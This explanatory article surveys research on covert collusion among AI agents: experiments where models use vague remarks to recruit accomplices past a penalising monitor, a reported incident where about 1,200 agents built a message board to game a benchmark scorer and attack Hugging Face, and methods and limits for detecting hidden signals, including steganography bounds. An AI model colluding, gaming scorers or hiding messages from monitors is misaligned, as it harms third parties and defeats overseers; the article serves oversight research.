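In some versions, a fourth player called the cop also reads the message and can deduct up to 35 points from the schemer. The table shows how often accomplices chose to take when a cop was present, with 50 trials in each cell. The researchers supplied the messages, taking the vague one from an earlier experiment with people.

| Message from the schemer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
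|---|---|---|---|
| Open proposal to take | 100 percent | 100 percent | 98 percent |
| Vague remark | 98 percent | 90 percent | 100 percent |
| No message | 46 percent | 56 percent | 40 percent |
| Open proposal to pass | 0 percent | 6 percent | 8 percent |

The vague remark worked nearly as well as an open proposal. It evidently conveyed something, because accomplices took in only about half of cases when there was no message. The cop usually understood the remark too, but on average deducted less for it than for an open proposal.

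The models were worse at writing vague messages themselves. In 50 attempts each with a cop present, Claude wrote nine indirect messages while intending to take, GPT-5.1 wrote one and Gemini wrote none. Kaushik and colleagues then let a schemer play 50 rounds and told it after each one how the accomplice had acted and how much the cop had deducted. With this feedback, Claude's and Gemini's messages became less direct and their payoffs rose, while GPT-5.1's payoffs changed little. The agents found this method themselves, as the sabotaging cooks in Overcooked did, but in both cases the researchers had set a goal that favored it. Here the instructions never mentioned vagueness, but they asked the schemer to find wording that would recruit the accomplice and keep the deduction low.

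### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI found and recruited one another although nobody had given them hidden roles. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

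OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. The agents were meant to work in isolation. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way, and most of the agents that began to look for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. Some of them noticed traces of other agents in an internal system they all used. On the evening of July 8, one agent left a request for help there.

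Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They mainly hoped to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began soon joined it. Their reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task.

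By this report's test, this was collusion. It harmed a third party, Hugging Face, and defeated OpenAI's purpose in running the benchmark. Agents also deliberately recruited others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments and often appointed another agent as a "recruiter". The recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give other agents useful information. Some recruiters put considerable pressure on their recruits.

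These recruits behaved more like the ordinary members of the Southampton team, which gave up points so that their leader could win, than like Robson's mutants, which cooperate because they benefit from it. But the Southampton programs followed a rule that people had written. METR attributes the agents' cooperation to a belief that the board's research would be useful to many of them and to a general inclination to help their "peers". One researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain the inclination, but the investigators did not examine the training.

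### Did the agents on the board use a handshake?

The agents mostly wrote in plain, heavily abbreviated English and said outright what they wanted. They asked questions, offered help, shared results and warned one another about problems. Within days they had developed conventions for addressing a particular agent, leaving messages in a mailbox, and claiming or vetoing a piece of work.

The agents consistently began their messages with the letters "zz", and METR's investigators think they did so for a practical reason. The agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top, where other agents would see them. The agent that started the board may have taken the idea from an existing entry whose name happened to begin with those letters. The prefix distinguished messages from other entries but did not separate friends from strangers, although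 it looks like a secret sign. Any agent that could read the board could copy it. The prefix also let the investigators concentrate on 1.2 million of the roughly 20 million entries in that part of the system, and a check of the rest found nothing that looked like intentional communication.

Agents recognized partners by the facts they stated about themselves. Many named themselves after their tasks, and agents with the same task formed teams. In one case, a newcomer announced that it had exactly the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget, and the founder passed its notes on to it. As in a handshake, the newcomer got the notes because of who it was, but its message was not arbitrary, since it gave the founder a good reason to choose it. A few agents also made conditional deals, such as offering to run a process for another agent if it would do the same in return.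 They could propose these deals directly, without a code.

A handshake is useful when agents have to pick out partners among others who might exploit or report them. Nearly every agent on the board was in the same position. About 95 percent of those involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's investigators noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because the sender and the reader were the same or similar models doing similar tasks. The schemers in Kaushik and colleagues' work were also copies of one model, but they had to find each other among ordinary colleagues who might have reported them.

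A controlled experiment also suggests that agents can coordinate without recognizing each other, as long as they recognize useful information. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), two of four agents each held half of a computation, while the other two had tasks they could finish alone. All four could write to a store, but nobody told them that it was shared or asked them to collaborate. The pair succeeded in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in another. When each agent had a private store instead, no pair succeeded. Models differed greatly in whether they wrote down a useful result, but once one was visible, agents read it in 493 of 501 runs.

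Mistaken identity eventually became a problem on OpenAI's message board. On July 13, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unintended action. Another agent raised the possibility of deliberate impersonation in its reasoning, since anyone could post under any name. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. Each published a public key under its name and signed its messages with the matching private key, so others could check that the holder of the private key had written them. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

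Signatures prevent impersonation in a way that arbitrary handshakes can't, because a mimic can copy an opening move but can't sign a new message without the private key. However, a signature proves only that the same agent is writing again, so a partner with a valid signature can still break its promises. The agents didn't invent this method, since digital signatures are a standard technique that a language model can know from its training.

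### How people found out

Agents had been leaving messages for one another on an earlier board by June 26, but no monitor recognized a signal, and people first noticed the communication when the volume of the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused a number of tests, erased the board on July 6 and allowed the experiments to restart on July 7. Erasing the messages removed the conventions but not whatever had led the agents to develop them, and by the afternoon of July 8 they had set up a new board. The board they used for the attack appeared a few hours later.

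The attack slowed early on July 12, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. METR could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

Anyone who looked in the right place could find the messages, but understanding them took a lot of work. Individual messages were hard to interpret out of context, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. METR's investigators therefore gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, whose mistakes sometimes went unnoticed for a while. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that their assistants had misled them. The overall scale of the incident is well documented, but accounts of what particular agents were thinking are less certain. SmarterArticles quotes Satya Nitta, a co-founder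 of Emergence, making a similar point about his own agents' slang, that "observability is not the same thing as understandability".

Several researchers told METR's investigators that the models involved in the July board had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May 2026. Similar boards have been reported among other companies' agents. In September 2026, the Nightingale Collective described another OpenAI case, on a wiki, in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

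## How can an overseer test for a handshake, and how well do the tests work?

OpenAI's staff discovered their agents' first message board because it caused an outage, but an overseer can't count on the next one to cause an outage too. Researchers have developed several tests that look for collusion directly, and which ones an overseer can use depends on what they have access to. An overseer who can rerun the agents can change a partner or a message and see how the agents respond. One who has only the logs can study results and messages, and a model's developer can also read its internal activity. Tests that read internal activity have the best measured results, but they do much worse when nobody told the agents to collude.

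### Swapping partners

Suppose agents A1 and A2 trained together, and so did B1 and B2. The overseer runs both pairs, then runs A1 with B2 and B1 with A2, and calculates

drop = average score with own partner − average score with swapped partner.

A large drop in score after a partner swap shows that the agents depend on their partners, but not that they collude. Hu and colleagues' ordinary Hanabi agents lost more than 21 of their 24 points only because they misunderstood each other's hints. To find out whether an agent mistreats strangers, the overseer has to look at what it does with them, as Cui and colleagues did when they counted sabotaging plays.

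To check for collusion, the overseer should also measure the effect on the outsider, who in the auction example is the seller. Items sell for about 60 when the two ring members meet. If they sell for close to 100 whenever one member faces a stranger, the seller's loss depends on who is bidding. This is better evidence of collusion than a drop in the bidders' own scores, but it doesn't prove that the bidders use a signal. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs have no handshake, yet they might also earn less after a swap, because each learned its responses against one particular rival.

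A small drop also doesn't rule out a handshake. If the strangers are copies of the same model, they may share the handshake. An unrelated partner may also make the right opening moves by chance, as Fortress3 and Fortress4 did with one of Knight and colleagues' evolved machines. The swap experiments on Hanabi and Overcooked measured coordination, so they don't show how many colluders a swap test would catch at a given false-positive rate.

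### Changing a message

A handshake requires both positive signaling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it has seen or is about to do, and positive listening, in which a message changes what the receiver does. Signaling can occur without listening, as when a bidder always writes "good luck" before dropping out but its rival ignores the remark. An overseer who finds only that messages predict the sender's own actions therefore hasn't established that there is a handshake.

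The direct test for listening is to replace the message and leave everything else unchanged. Let p(a | do(m)) be the probability that the receiver takes action a when the overseer makes it receive message m. If the overseer chooses each message with probability p(m), then p(a) is the receiver's average probability of taking action a. The message's causal influence is

C = Σₘ p(m) Σₐ p(a | do(m)) log₂ [p(a | do(m)) / p(a)].

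The result is in bits. It is 0 if the receiver acts the same way whatever message it reads, and 1 if each of two equally likely messages always leads to its own action.

Kaushik and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their points game, where an accomplice decides whether to join a schemer in taking points from a victim. They kept the payoffs and the watching cop the same and removed the schemer's vague remark in two ways. Some accomplices saw no mention of a message, and others learned that the schemer had sent one but it had not arrived. The last column shows the formula applied to their results, with the vague remark and no message as the two equally likely options.

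| Accomplice | Took after vague remark | Took with no message | Took after a lost message | Influence of the remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 percent | 46 percent | 40 percent | 0.29 bits |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 percent | 56 percent | 10 percent | 0.11 bits |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 percent | 40 percent | 42 percent | 0.40 bits |

The remark clearly influenced all three models, but the size of the effect depends on what replaces it. If the alternative is an open proposal to pass, the vague remark's influence on Claude rises from 0.29 to 0.93 bits. Deleting a message can also change behavior. Gemini's accomplices took much less often when they knew a message was missing. They said the cop's penalty would probably deter the schemer and nothing now confirmed otherwise.

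Influence can also be innocent, because useful messages are supposed to change what the receiver does. If one agent writes that a payment test is failing and another goes to fix it, the message has a large causal influence without any collusion. An overseer could help tell these cases apart by changing only the wording of a message and keeping the task-relevant information. If the receiver then acts differently, the wording was probably a signal. This test would work better for an arbitrary code than for the hints that Gemini's schemers used, because those hints were part of the technical discussion.

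Removing a single message can also miss a handshake that builds up gradually. In the earlier example, three successful hints raised the odds that an agent was a schemer from 1:1 to 8:1. Without one of the hints, the odds would still be 4:1, and the partner might act the same way. The overseer would have to remove the hints together, and to do that it must know which messages are hints.

An overseer who can't rerun the agents can look for statistical dependence in their past actions. If X and Y are the actions of two agents, their mutual information is

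I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))].

Suppose two bidders each drop out of half the auctions. If they decide independently, both drop out of a quarter of the auctions, and the mutual information between their decisions is 0. If exactly one drops out every time, the mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value. A bidding ring could produce this pattern, but so could two honest haulage firms, one with trucks only in the north and the other only in the south. The overseer can rule out this explanation by comparing auctions within the same region, but this method works only for causes that appear in the records.

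### Measuring who gains

An overseer who doesn't know what signal to look for can check whether some agents do suspiciously well at the expense of others. *Colosseum* does this for tasks in which a formula scores how good each joint decision is for the team. Groups of language model agents schedule meetings, divide up software tickets or arrange patient transfers between hospitals. The agents talk before they choose, and the formula credits each one with part of the team's reward.

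The basic measure is regret. An agent's regret is the reward it would have received from its best available choice, with everyone else's choices unchanged, minus the reward it did receive. The audit then compares the suspected coalition with the remaining agents:

coalition advantage = average regret of the others − average regret of the coalition.

Suppose agents A and B have regrets of 1 and 0, while C and D have regrets of 4 and 3. The average regret is 0.5 for A and B and 3.5 for C and D, so the coalition of A and B has an advantage of 3 points. This could be luck, or A and B might be better at the task, so the auditors compare it with the pair's advantage in runs where they had no private way to communicate.

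They also measure how far the team's total reward falls below the best possible, but this can miss a careful coalition. In the hospital task, some coalitions included the agent that hands out shared resources. When the researchers told such a coalition to benefit itself without lowering the team's reward, the team did about as well as it did with honest agents. The coalition's own regret was low, and it usually had an advantage over the other agents.

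In its main experiment, *Colosseum* gave two agents a private channel without telling them to misuse it. The pair's advantage was larger than in runs with only a public channel for 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence of collusion. If the private channel had no effect, about half the models would still show a rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so about one time in three. When *Colosseum* also told the pair to maximize its joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 models, which would happen by chance about one time in a hundred.

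The researchers also had GPT-5.4 rate the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The rating rose by at least one point for 2 of the 19 models without the instruction and for 15 with it. But models whose messages looked more suspicious did not tend to gain a larger advantage. Some agents planned to collude and then made choices that gained them little, while others gained an advantage without writing anything GPT-5.4 rated as suspicious. An overseer who checks only messages or only results will therefore miss some cases.

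A pair may show a higher advantage only because it could communicate more. Two employees with a private chat may coordinate better than their colleagues without wanting to harm anyone, and the experiment couldn't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the extra communication. The audit also requires the overseer to know which agents might form the coalition. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, so testing them all with a false-positive rate of 5 percent would flag about two pairs even if nobody colluded.

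### Reading the messages

Many overseers will have conversation logs but no formula for the ideal result, so the obvious approach is to have another language model read the logs. Kaushik and colleagues tried this on the simulated work channel where two hidden schemers looked for each other. They built three kinds of monitor with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, making nine monitors. One kind scored each message separately, another kept notes as it read, and the third read the complete conversation afterward and scored each agent. None could see the agents' private notes.

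The handshakes that Gemini's schemers worked out without advice on signaling come closest to emergent ones. On these, the nine monitors had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.70. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, they flagged at least one of the two schemers in 17 to 45 percent of successful handshakes. Flagging 5 percent of agents at random would catch at least one of the two about 10 percent of the time, so the weakest monitors were not far above chance.

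At a stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the six monitors that read messages as they arrived each caught between one and five of the 180 schemers in these trials, compared with about two for random flagging.

Monitors did better when Gemini's schemers had received advice on signaling. When reading complete conversations, the Gemini monitor caught 82 percent of handshakes by advised schemers but only 22 percent of those by unadvised ones, and the Claude monitor caught 78 and 38 percent. The advised schemers more often used explicit language about pairing or numerical codes, which may have made them easier to spot. A developer who tests a monitor only on agents with detailed instructions to collude may overestimate how well it will work on agents that improvise.

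Seeing more of the conversation didn't reliably help. Monitors that kept notes were better at catching Gemini's advised schemers, but not its unadvised ones. In 31 of the study's 36 combinations of schemer and monitor, the monitor caught fewer than half of the successful handshakes at the 5 percent rate.

The monitors might have failed because they hadn't been told what to look for. To test this, Kaushik and colleagues wrote descriptions of the schemers' methods from two thirds of the trials and gave them to monitors that judged the remaining third. These monitors caught 27 to 54 percent of the handshakes made without advice. The benefit of the descriptions varied greatly. Against Claude's advised schemers, the share caught by the Gemini monitor that read complete conversations rose from 45 to 93 percent, while the share caught by the Gemini monitor that scored single messages fell from 32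 to 26 percent.

A description also has to fit the case, because the wrong one can be worse than none. When Kaushik and colleagues used descriptions from the advised trials on the unadvised ones, the share of schemers caught rose from 17 to 34 percent for a Claude monitor that kept notes, but fell from 17 to 2 percent for a Gemini monitor that scored single messages.

Messages that look suspicious to any of these monitors may just be agents doing their jobs. Engineers on a payment project, for example, have good reasons to discuss access keys and to suggest that two people approve a change. A monitor that is better at interpreting messages may not solve this. In the points game, the cops identified the vague remark as an attempt to collude in 81 to 99 percent of their explanations. When they gave less than the full penalty, they explained that the schemer could plausibly deny the attempt.

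Kaushik and colleagues describe this with two thresholds. A partner acts once the evidence in a message reaches θ_C, while a monitor acts only once the evidence reaches a higher level, θ_D. A message that falls between the two therefore prompts the partner to act without triggering the monitor. As in the points game, the partner can tolerate the mistakes that come from acting on weak evidence. An overseer who lowered θ_D to θ_C would accuse many more innocent agents.

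### Monitors that know the scheme

Coded signals are a different problem because an outsider can't infer their meaning from the topic. Rose and colleagues included such a case in NARCBench, a set of scenarios for testing collusion detectors. Four language model agents play blackjack. In half the games, one player tracks which cards have appeared and uses ordinary table talk to tell a partner when the remaining cards favor a large bet. The pair agrees on a new code before each of these games. The other games are honest.

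The researchers gave two language models the table talk and varied how much the models knew about the scheme. There were 20 games of each type.

| Monitor | What it was given | Colluding games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | general instruction | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | description of the card-counting threat | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | description and card-counting examples | 2 | 0 |
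| Claude Sonnet 5 | general instruction | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | description of the card-counting threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | description and card-counting examples | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | examples of collusion on committees | 11 | 0 |

With only a general instruction, Claude flagged every run and produced no useful results. Carissa Cullen, one of the researchers, describes this outcome in Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* With a description and suitable examples, Claude made no mistakes, even though none of the examples used the same codes as the test games. When the examples came from committee votes instead, it caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games. A strong monitor can therefore recognize a hidden signal if the overseer already knows what kind of scheme to expect.

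The small number of honest games, only 20, is also a reason for caution about the perfect score. A monitor that flagged 14 percent of honest games would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 20. A casino with thousands of honest tables would need a much larger test before relying on the result.

### Looking inside the models

Rose and colleagues' main method doesn't depend on what the agents say. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If z is the list of activations and d the list of weights, the agent's score is

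s = z · d = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … .

If the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5 and their weights are 0.6, −0.8 and 0, multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score of 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but the calculation is the same. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, uses labeled examples to find the weights that best separate colluding agents from honest ones.

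The examples came from committees of four agents that voted on questions such as which of two patients should receive a liver. In each collusion run, two members had secret instructions to push for a particular option and agreed on their approach in private before the public discussion. Rose and colleagues discarded runs in which the pair had not worked together, leaving 36 of 50. To check that the probe wasn't just recognizing one subject, they trained it on 16 subjects, such as medicine and finance, and tested it on a seventeenth, repeating this until they had tested it on all 17.

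A single agent's score may be only mildly unusual, so the researchers compared five ways to judge the whole group. Suppose the four agents score 2.1, 1.7, 0.4 and 0.2.

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, 2.1.
- Deception Split subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, which gives 1.9 − 0.3 = 1.6. It assumes that the overseer knows how many agents are colluding.
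- The Asymmetry Probe feeds the split, the range, the variance and the average of the scores into a second classifier.
- Sorted Concatenation lines up all the agents' activations, from the most to the least suspicious agent, and trains a classifier on the combined list.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another. It treats low similarity as suspicious, on the theory that sending or decoding a hidden signal changes how an agent processes the shared conversation.

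For each of the four models tested, at least three of the five methods reached an AUROC of 1.00 on committees in unfamiliar subject areas. The harder test was to use the same probes, without retraining, on the blackjack game and six new kinds of task, such as reviewing code, recommending stocks and writing news stories. The table shows the range from the weakest to the strongest of the five methods.

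| Model | AUROC on the six new tasks | AUROC on blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

GPT-OSS-20B's figures cover only three of the six new tasks, because the model produced no usable examples of collusion in the other three. An earlier version of the study used only Qwen3-32B and reported averages of 0.60 to 0.86 across all the new settings, including blackjack.

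The blackjack results are striking because the probes weren't trained on any card games, and most text monitors did badly on the same conversations. In the earlier version, Rose and colleagues also found preliminary signs that the receiving agent's activations changed most at the words that carried the code. No method was best in every setting. On blackjack, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 for GPT-OSS-20B, while Deception Split scored 0.40, worse than chance. An overseer has to choose a method before knowing which kind of collusion will occur, so the top of each range is an optimistic estimate of how well the tests would work in practice.

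Detection was also poor at a strict threshold, even where the AUROC was high. For Llama-3.1-70B, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 on the six new tasks but caught only 38 percent of colluding runs at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Detection was harder in larger groups. The best method's AUROC on these tasks fell from 0.88 with two colluders among four Qwen agents to 0.64 with two among eight. On blackjack, all five methods still scored above 0.99.

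When the researchers told the Qwen agents that they were being evaluated, the agents still colluded, and the best method's average AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.83.

### Does the probe detect collusion or the instruction to collude?

The main alternative explanation for a high score is that the probe has learned to recognize the agent's instructions rather than collusion. The colluders on the committees had prompts telling them to push for a particular option and hide the reason, and the honest members did not. A model's activations depend on all the text in its context, so the probe might pick up traces of those prompts. A probe that relied on these traces would be of little use against agents that learned to collude without being told to.

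As precautions, Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions, gave some honest agents an aggressive manner, and used the same final question for every agent. They also trained a second probe to separate two random groups of honest agents, and it did no better than chance. This result rules out some general faults in the method, but not the objection about prompts, because neither group had instructions to collude. The success on new tasks is better evidence, although the colluders there also had secret instructions.

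The most relevant tests therefore use agents without such instructions. In one, two agents repeatedly judged each other's work. A software bug kept their messages too short to contain enough information for a proper check, but they sometimes approved the work anyway. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of the 480 rounds as collusive and applied the probes they had trained on committees.

| Method | AUROC |
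|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.73 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.64 |
| Deception Split | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.50 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.49 |

The three methods that rely only on the agents' suspicion scores did no better than chance. This could mean that the probe recognizes instructions, or that these agents weren't colluding in the same sense. An agent that approves work it can't check may just have poor judgment. Only 2 of the 229 collusive cases contained reasoning that openly discussed collusion.

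Another test imitated part of the OpenAI incident, with a request for help on a shared message board. In 1,152 runs of four-agent groups, only four agents posted a solution. The five methods had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.74, but four examples are far too few to measure a detector's performance. The two tests give little reason to expect that a probe trained on agents told to collude will reliably find agents that collude without being told to.

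Rose and colleagues suggest collecting evidence over several interactions instead of deciding after one. The overseer starts with an evidence total of W₀ = 1 and multiplies it by a new factor eₜ after each interaction:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × eₜ.

The factor is above 1 when the agents look more like colluders and below 1 when they look more innocent. For innocent agents, it must average at most 1, whatever happened earlier. If the overseer raises an alarm only when W reaches 1/α, the chance of ever accusing an innocent group is at most α, however often the overseer checks. With α at 1 percent, W must reach 100. If every interaction doubled W, the alarm would come after the seventh, when W is 128. Rose and colleagues describe this procedure but leave large-scale tests to later work.

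Probes take relatively little compute, but the overseer must be able to read the model's activations. As Oxford Engineering notes, developers can read those of their own models, and so can anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights. A company whose agent deals with a competitor's agent usually can't read the other agent's activations.

### When the agents belong to different organizations

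Competing suppliers might each send an agent to bid on a shared procurement platform. The platform's operator sees the bids and perhaps the messages, but the suppliers won't let it inspect their models or private instructions. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this situation that uses only the agents' messages, timing and calls to software tools on the shared system.

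The detector combines five kinds of evidence. The most important is the mutual information, measured over many runs, between what an agent writes or does and a result such as who wins the auction. The detector also checks for wording that differs from normal messages in the same setting and for unusual patterns in the agents' timing or tool use.

The remaining test shuffles the agents' identities. Suppose two bidders meet in 20 auctions, and in each one exactly one of them opens with a certain phrase. The bidder that uses the phrase wins 18 times. The overseer now repeatedly assigns the phrase to one of the two bidders at random in each auction. On average the phrase would match the winner 10 times, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The observed result is

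z = (18 − 10) / 2.2 ≈ 3.6

standard deviations above that average, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the phrase could be "available from stock", and bidders that have an item in stock may offer lower prices. The test shows that the phrase predicts the winner, and the overseer still has to find out why.

A classifier combines the five kinds of evidence into one score. The operator collects episodes without collusion and sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 1 percent, score above it. This method requires no assumptions about how the scores are distributed, but it works only if the innocent agents the operator meets later behave like those in the collected episodes. A new supplier with an unusual writing style could set off false alarms. The operator also needs to be confident that the collected episodes are free of collusion, which is difficult when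 it can't inspect any of the agents.

Ghanem has not yet measured how well the detector works. He labels the performance figures in the paper as placeholders that illustrate the results he expects. The planned experiments include bidding, peer review and code review, with groups of 4 to 16 agents and a monitor that has access to as little as a quarter of the activity. Ghanem expects code review to be the hardest of these settings, because comments and tool calls give agents the most ways to pass a signal.

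## How well can a signal be hidden, and what does that mean for detection?

A monitor that reads agents' messages can work only if signaling agents write at least slightly differently from innocent ones. When the difference is small, even a perfect monitor needs thousands of messages to detect it, while a handshake may take only three or four. Language models can already hide signals that short. Agents usually share no secret that the monitor lacks when they first meet, although common training or a long history together may give them something close to one.

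### The prisoners' problem

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two accomplices in separate prison cells who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters on the condition that he can read everything. The prisoners accept because they have no other way to communicate, and they try to hide the plan inside letters about harmless subjects. If the warden notices a hidden message, they can't go through with the escape.

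*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000, revised from a 1998 paper) models this as a statistical problem. The warden knows how the prisoners ordinarily write and what method they would use to hide a message, but not the secret key they agreed on beforehand. He has to decide whether each letter contains a hidden message, and he can either wrongly accuse the prisoners or miss a message.

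His chances depend on how much the two kinds of letter differ. Let P(x) be the probability that an ordinary message is x, and Q(x) the probability that a message with a signal is x. Cachin measures the difference by the relative entropy, or divergence:

d = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

If d is 0, the two kinds of message are equally likely to take any given form, and the warden learns nothing by reading them. Cachin calls such a method perfectly secure.

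Suppose innocent agents open half their messages with "Hello" and half with "Hi", while signaling agents choose "Hello" 52.2 percent of the time. Then

d = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.522) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.478) ≈ 0.001.

This figure uses natural logarithms. Cachin uses logarithms to base 2, which would make it about 0.0014 bits.

### How many messages a monitor needs

Whatever method a monitor uses, it ends up raising an alarm for some set A of possible messages and staying silent for the rest. Its false-positive rate is P(A), and it catches a share Q(A) of the signals, so

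false-positive rate + miss rate = P(A) + 1 − Q(A) = 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)].

A good monitor makes the gap Q(A) − P(A) large. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the gap can never exceed √(D/2), where D is the divergence of everything the monitor has seen. The probabilities of independent messages multiply, so their logarithms add up, and n messages with a divergence of d each have a total divergence of nd. Therefore

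false-positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(nd/2).

Ghanem applies the same inequality to colluding agents. It holds for every possible monitor that sees only the messages.

Suppose an overseer wants the two error rates to add up to no more than 0.1, for example 5 percent of innocent agents flagged and 5 percent of signals missed. Then √(nd/2) must be at least 0.9, so n must be at least 1.62/d. With d = 0.001, the monitor needs at least 1,620 messages, but it may need more. In the greeting example, the best possible test, counting how often an agent writes "Hello", needs about 5,400 messages to reach the same accuracy.

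The next table gives the upper limit on the share of signals a monitor can catch at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. In the last column, agents use a much cruder signal, saying "Hello" 71 percent of the time.

| Messages seen | Limit when d = 0.001 | Limit when d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.5 percent | 50 percent |
| 40 | 19 percent | no limit |
| 400 | 50 percent | no limit |
| 1,620 | 95 percent | no limit |

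A handshake of four messages can therefore be almost undetectable if each message is only slightly unusual. It is even harder to detect if the warden must never accuse an innocent prisoner, a restriction that Cachin also considers. The miss rate is then at least e^(−nd), so with four messages and d = 0.001 the warden would miss at least 99.6 percent of signals.

Agents that keep using the same handshake give the overseer more evidence. At four messages per encounter, 405 encounters provide the 1,620 messages, and Cachin notes that with enough independent repetitions the miss rate of a good test falls exponentially. The overseer has to keep each agent's records together across sessions, because a monitor that starts afresh in every session never accumulates enough evidence. By Ghanem's analysis, an overseer who sees only a random quarter of the messages gets at most a quarter of the divergence,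 so it would need at least 1,620 encounters instead of 405.

### When nobody knows what ordinary messages look like

Real monitors face a harder task than Cachin's warden, who is assumed to know both P and Q exactly. Cachin warned that his model is only as good as its description of real data.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that no such description of innocent reasoning is available for language models. To collect innocent examples, a researcher would first have to know which examples contain hidden messages, which is what the test is supposed to determine. Ordinary reasoning also varies a lot between models. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage of strange vocabulary from OpenAI's o3 model, and they can't tell whether it was a code or a harmless result of training.

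They propose to look at what a message enables its reader to do. The overseer gives the same message to the suspected receiver and to a "sentinel", a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is

gap = receiver's gain from the message − sentinel's gain from the message.

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel each solve 40 percent of a set of problems without the message. With it, the receiver solves 90 percent and the sentinel 50 percent. The receiver gained 50 points and the sentinel 10, a gap of 40 points, so four fifths of the message's usefulness was available only to the receiver.

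This comparison can in principle expose a signal that leaves no statistical trace in the text. But it requires a suitable sentinel and a task in which the hidden content makes a difference. A sentinel weaker than the receiver may gain less from a message for innocent reasons. A sentinel that is a copy of the receiver may understand the code just as well, which would remove the gap.

### What language models can hide

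Research on hidden messages between language model agents largely began with Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*. They defined secret collusion as two or more agents using steganography to conceal the true nature of their interactions from oversight. They reported that this ability was rising in the leading models of the time and that monitoring was a limited countermeasure. Later experiments have measured the ability and its limits more precisely.

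*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether 34 models could hide a given sequence of numbers in the answer to an everyday question. Many could hardly do it. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, hid sequences of eight single digits without a mistake, and a language model acting as a monitor did not notice. Longer sequences that included larger numbers were much harder. Claude Opus 4.5 got 79 percent of the numbers right when these sequences had eight digits in total, but only 12 percent when they had 50, and no model hid 16 or more digits perfectly.

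Karpov also tested whether models could work out a problem in hidden form while appearing to discuss something else. None of the five models could do this reliably. In 18 combinations of model and task, the success rate never exceeded 11 percent and was usually zero. The models did at least as well when they wrote 400 meaningless filler characters before answering, so the hidden text gave them no real help.

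For a handshake, the first result matters more than the second, because two agents need only a short signal to recognize each other, not a hidden argument. The best models could already hide such a signal. The ability also tended to grow from one generation to the next, with average accuracy rising from 43 percent for Claude Opus 4 to 55 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The exceptions were mostly models that refused to take part, such as Claude Opus 4.7. Refusing a direct request is weak evidence of what a model would do if a hidden signal earned it a reward.

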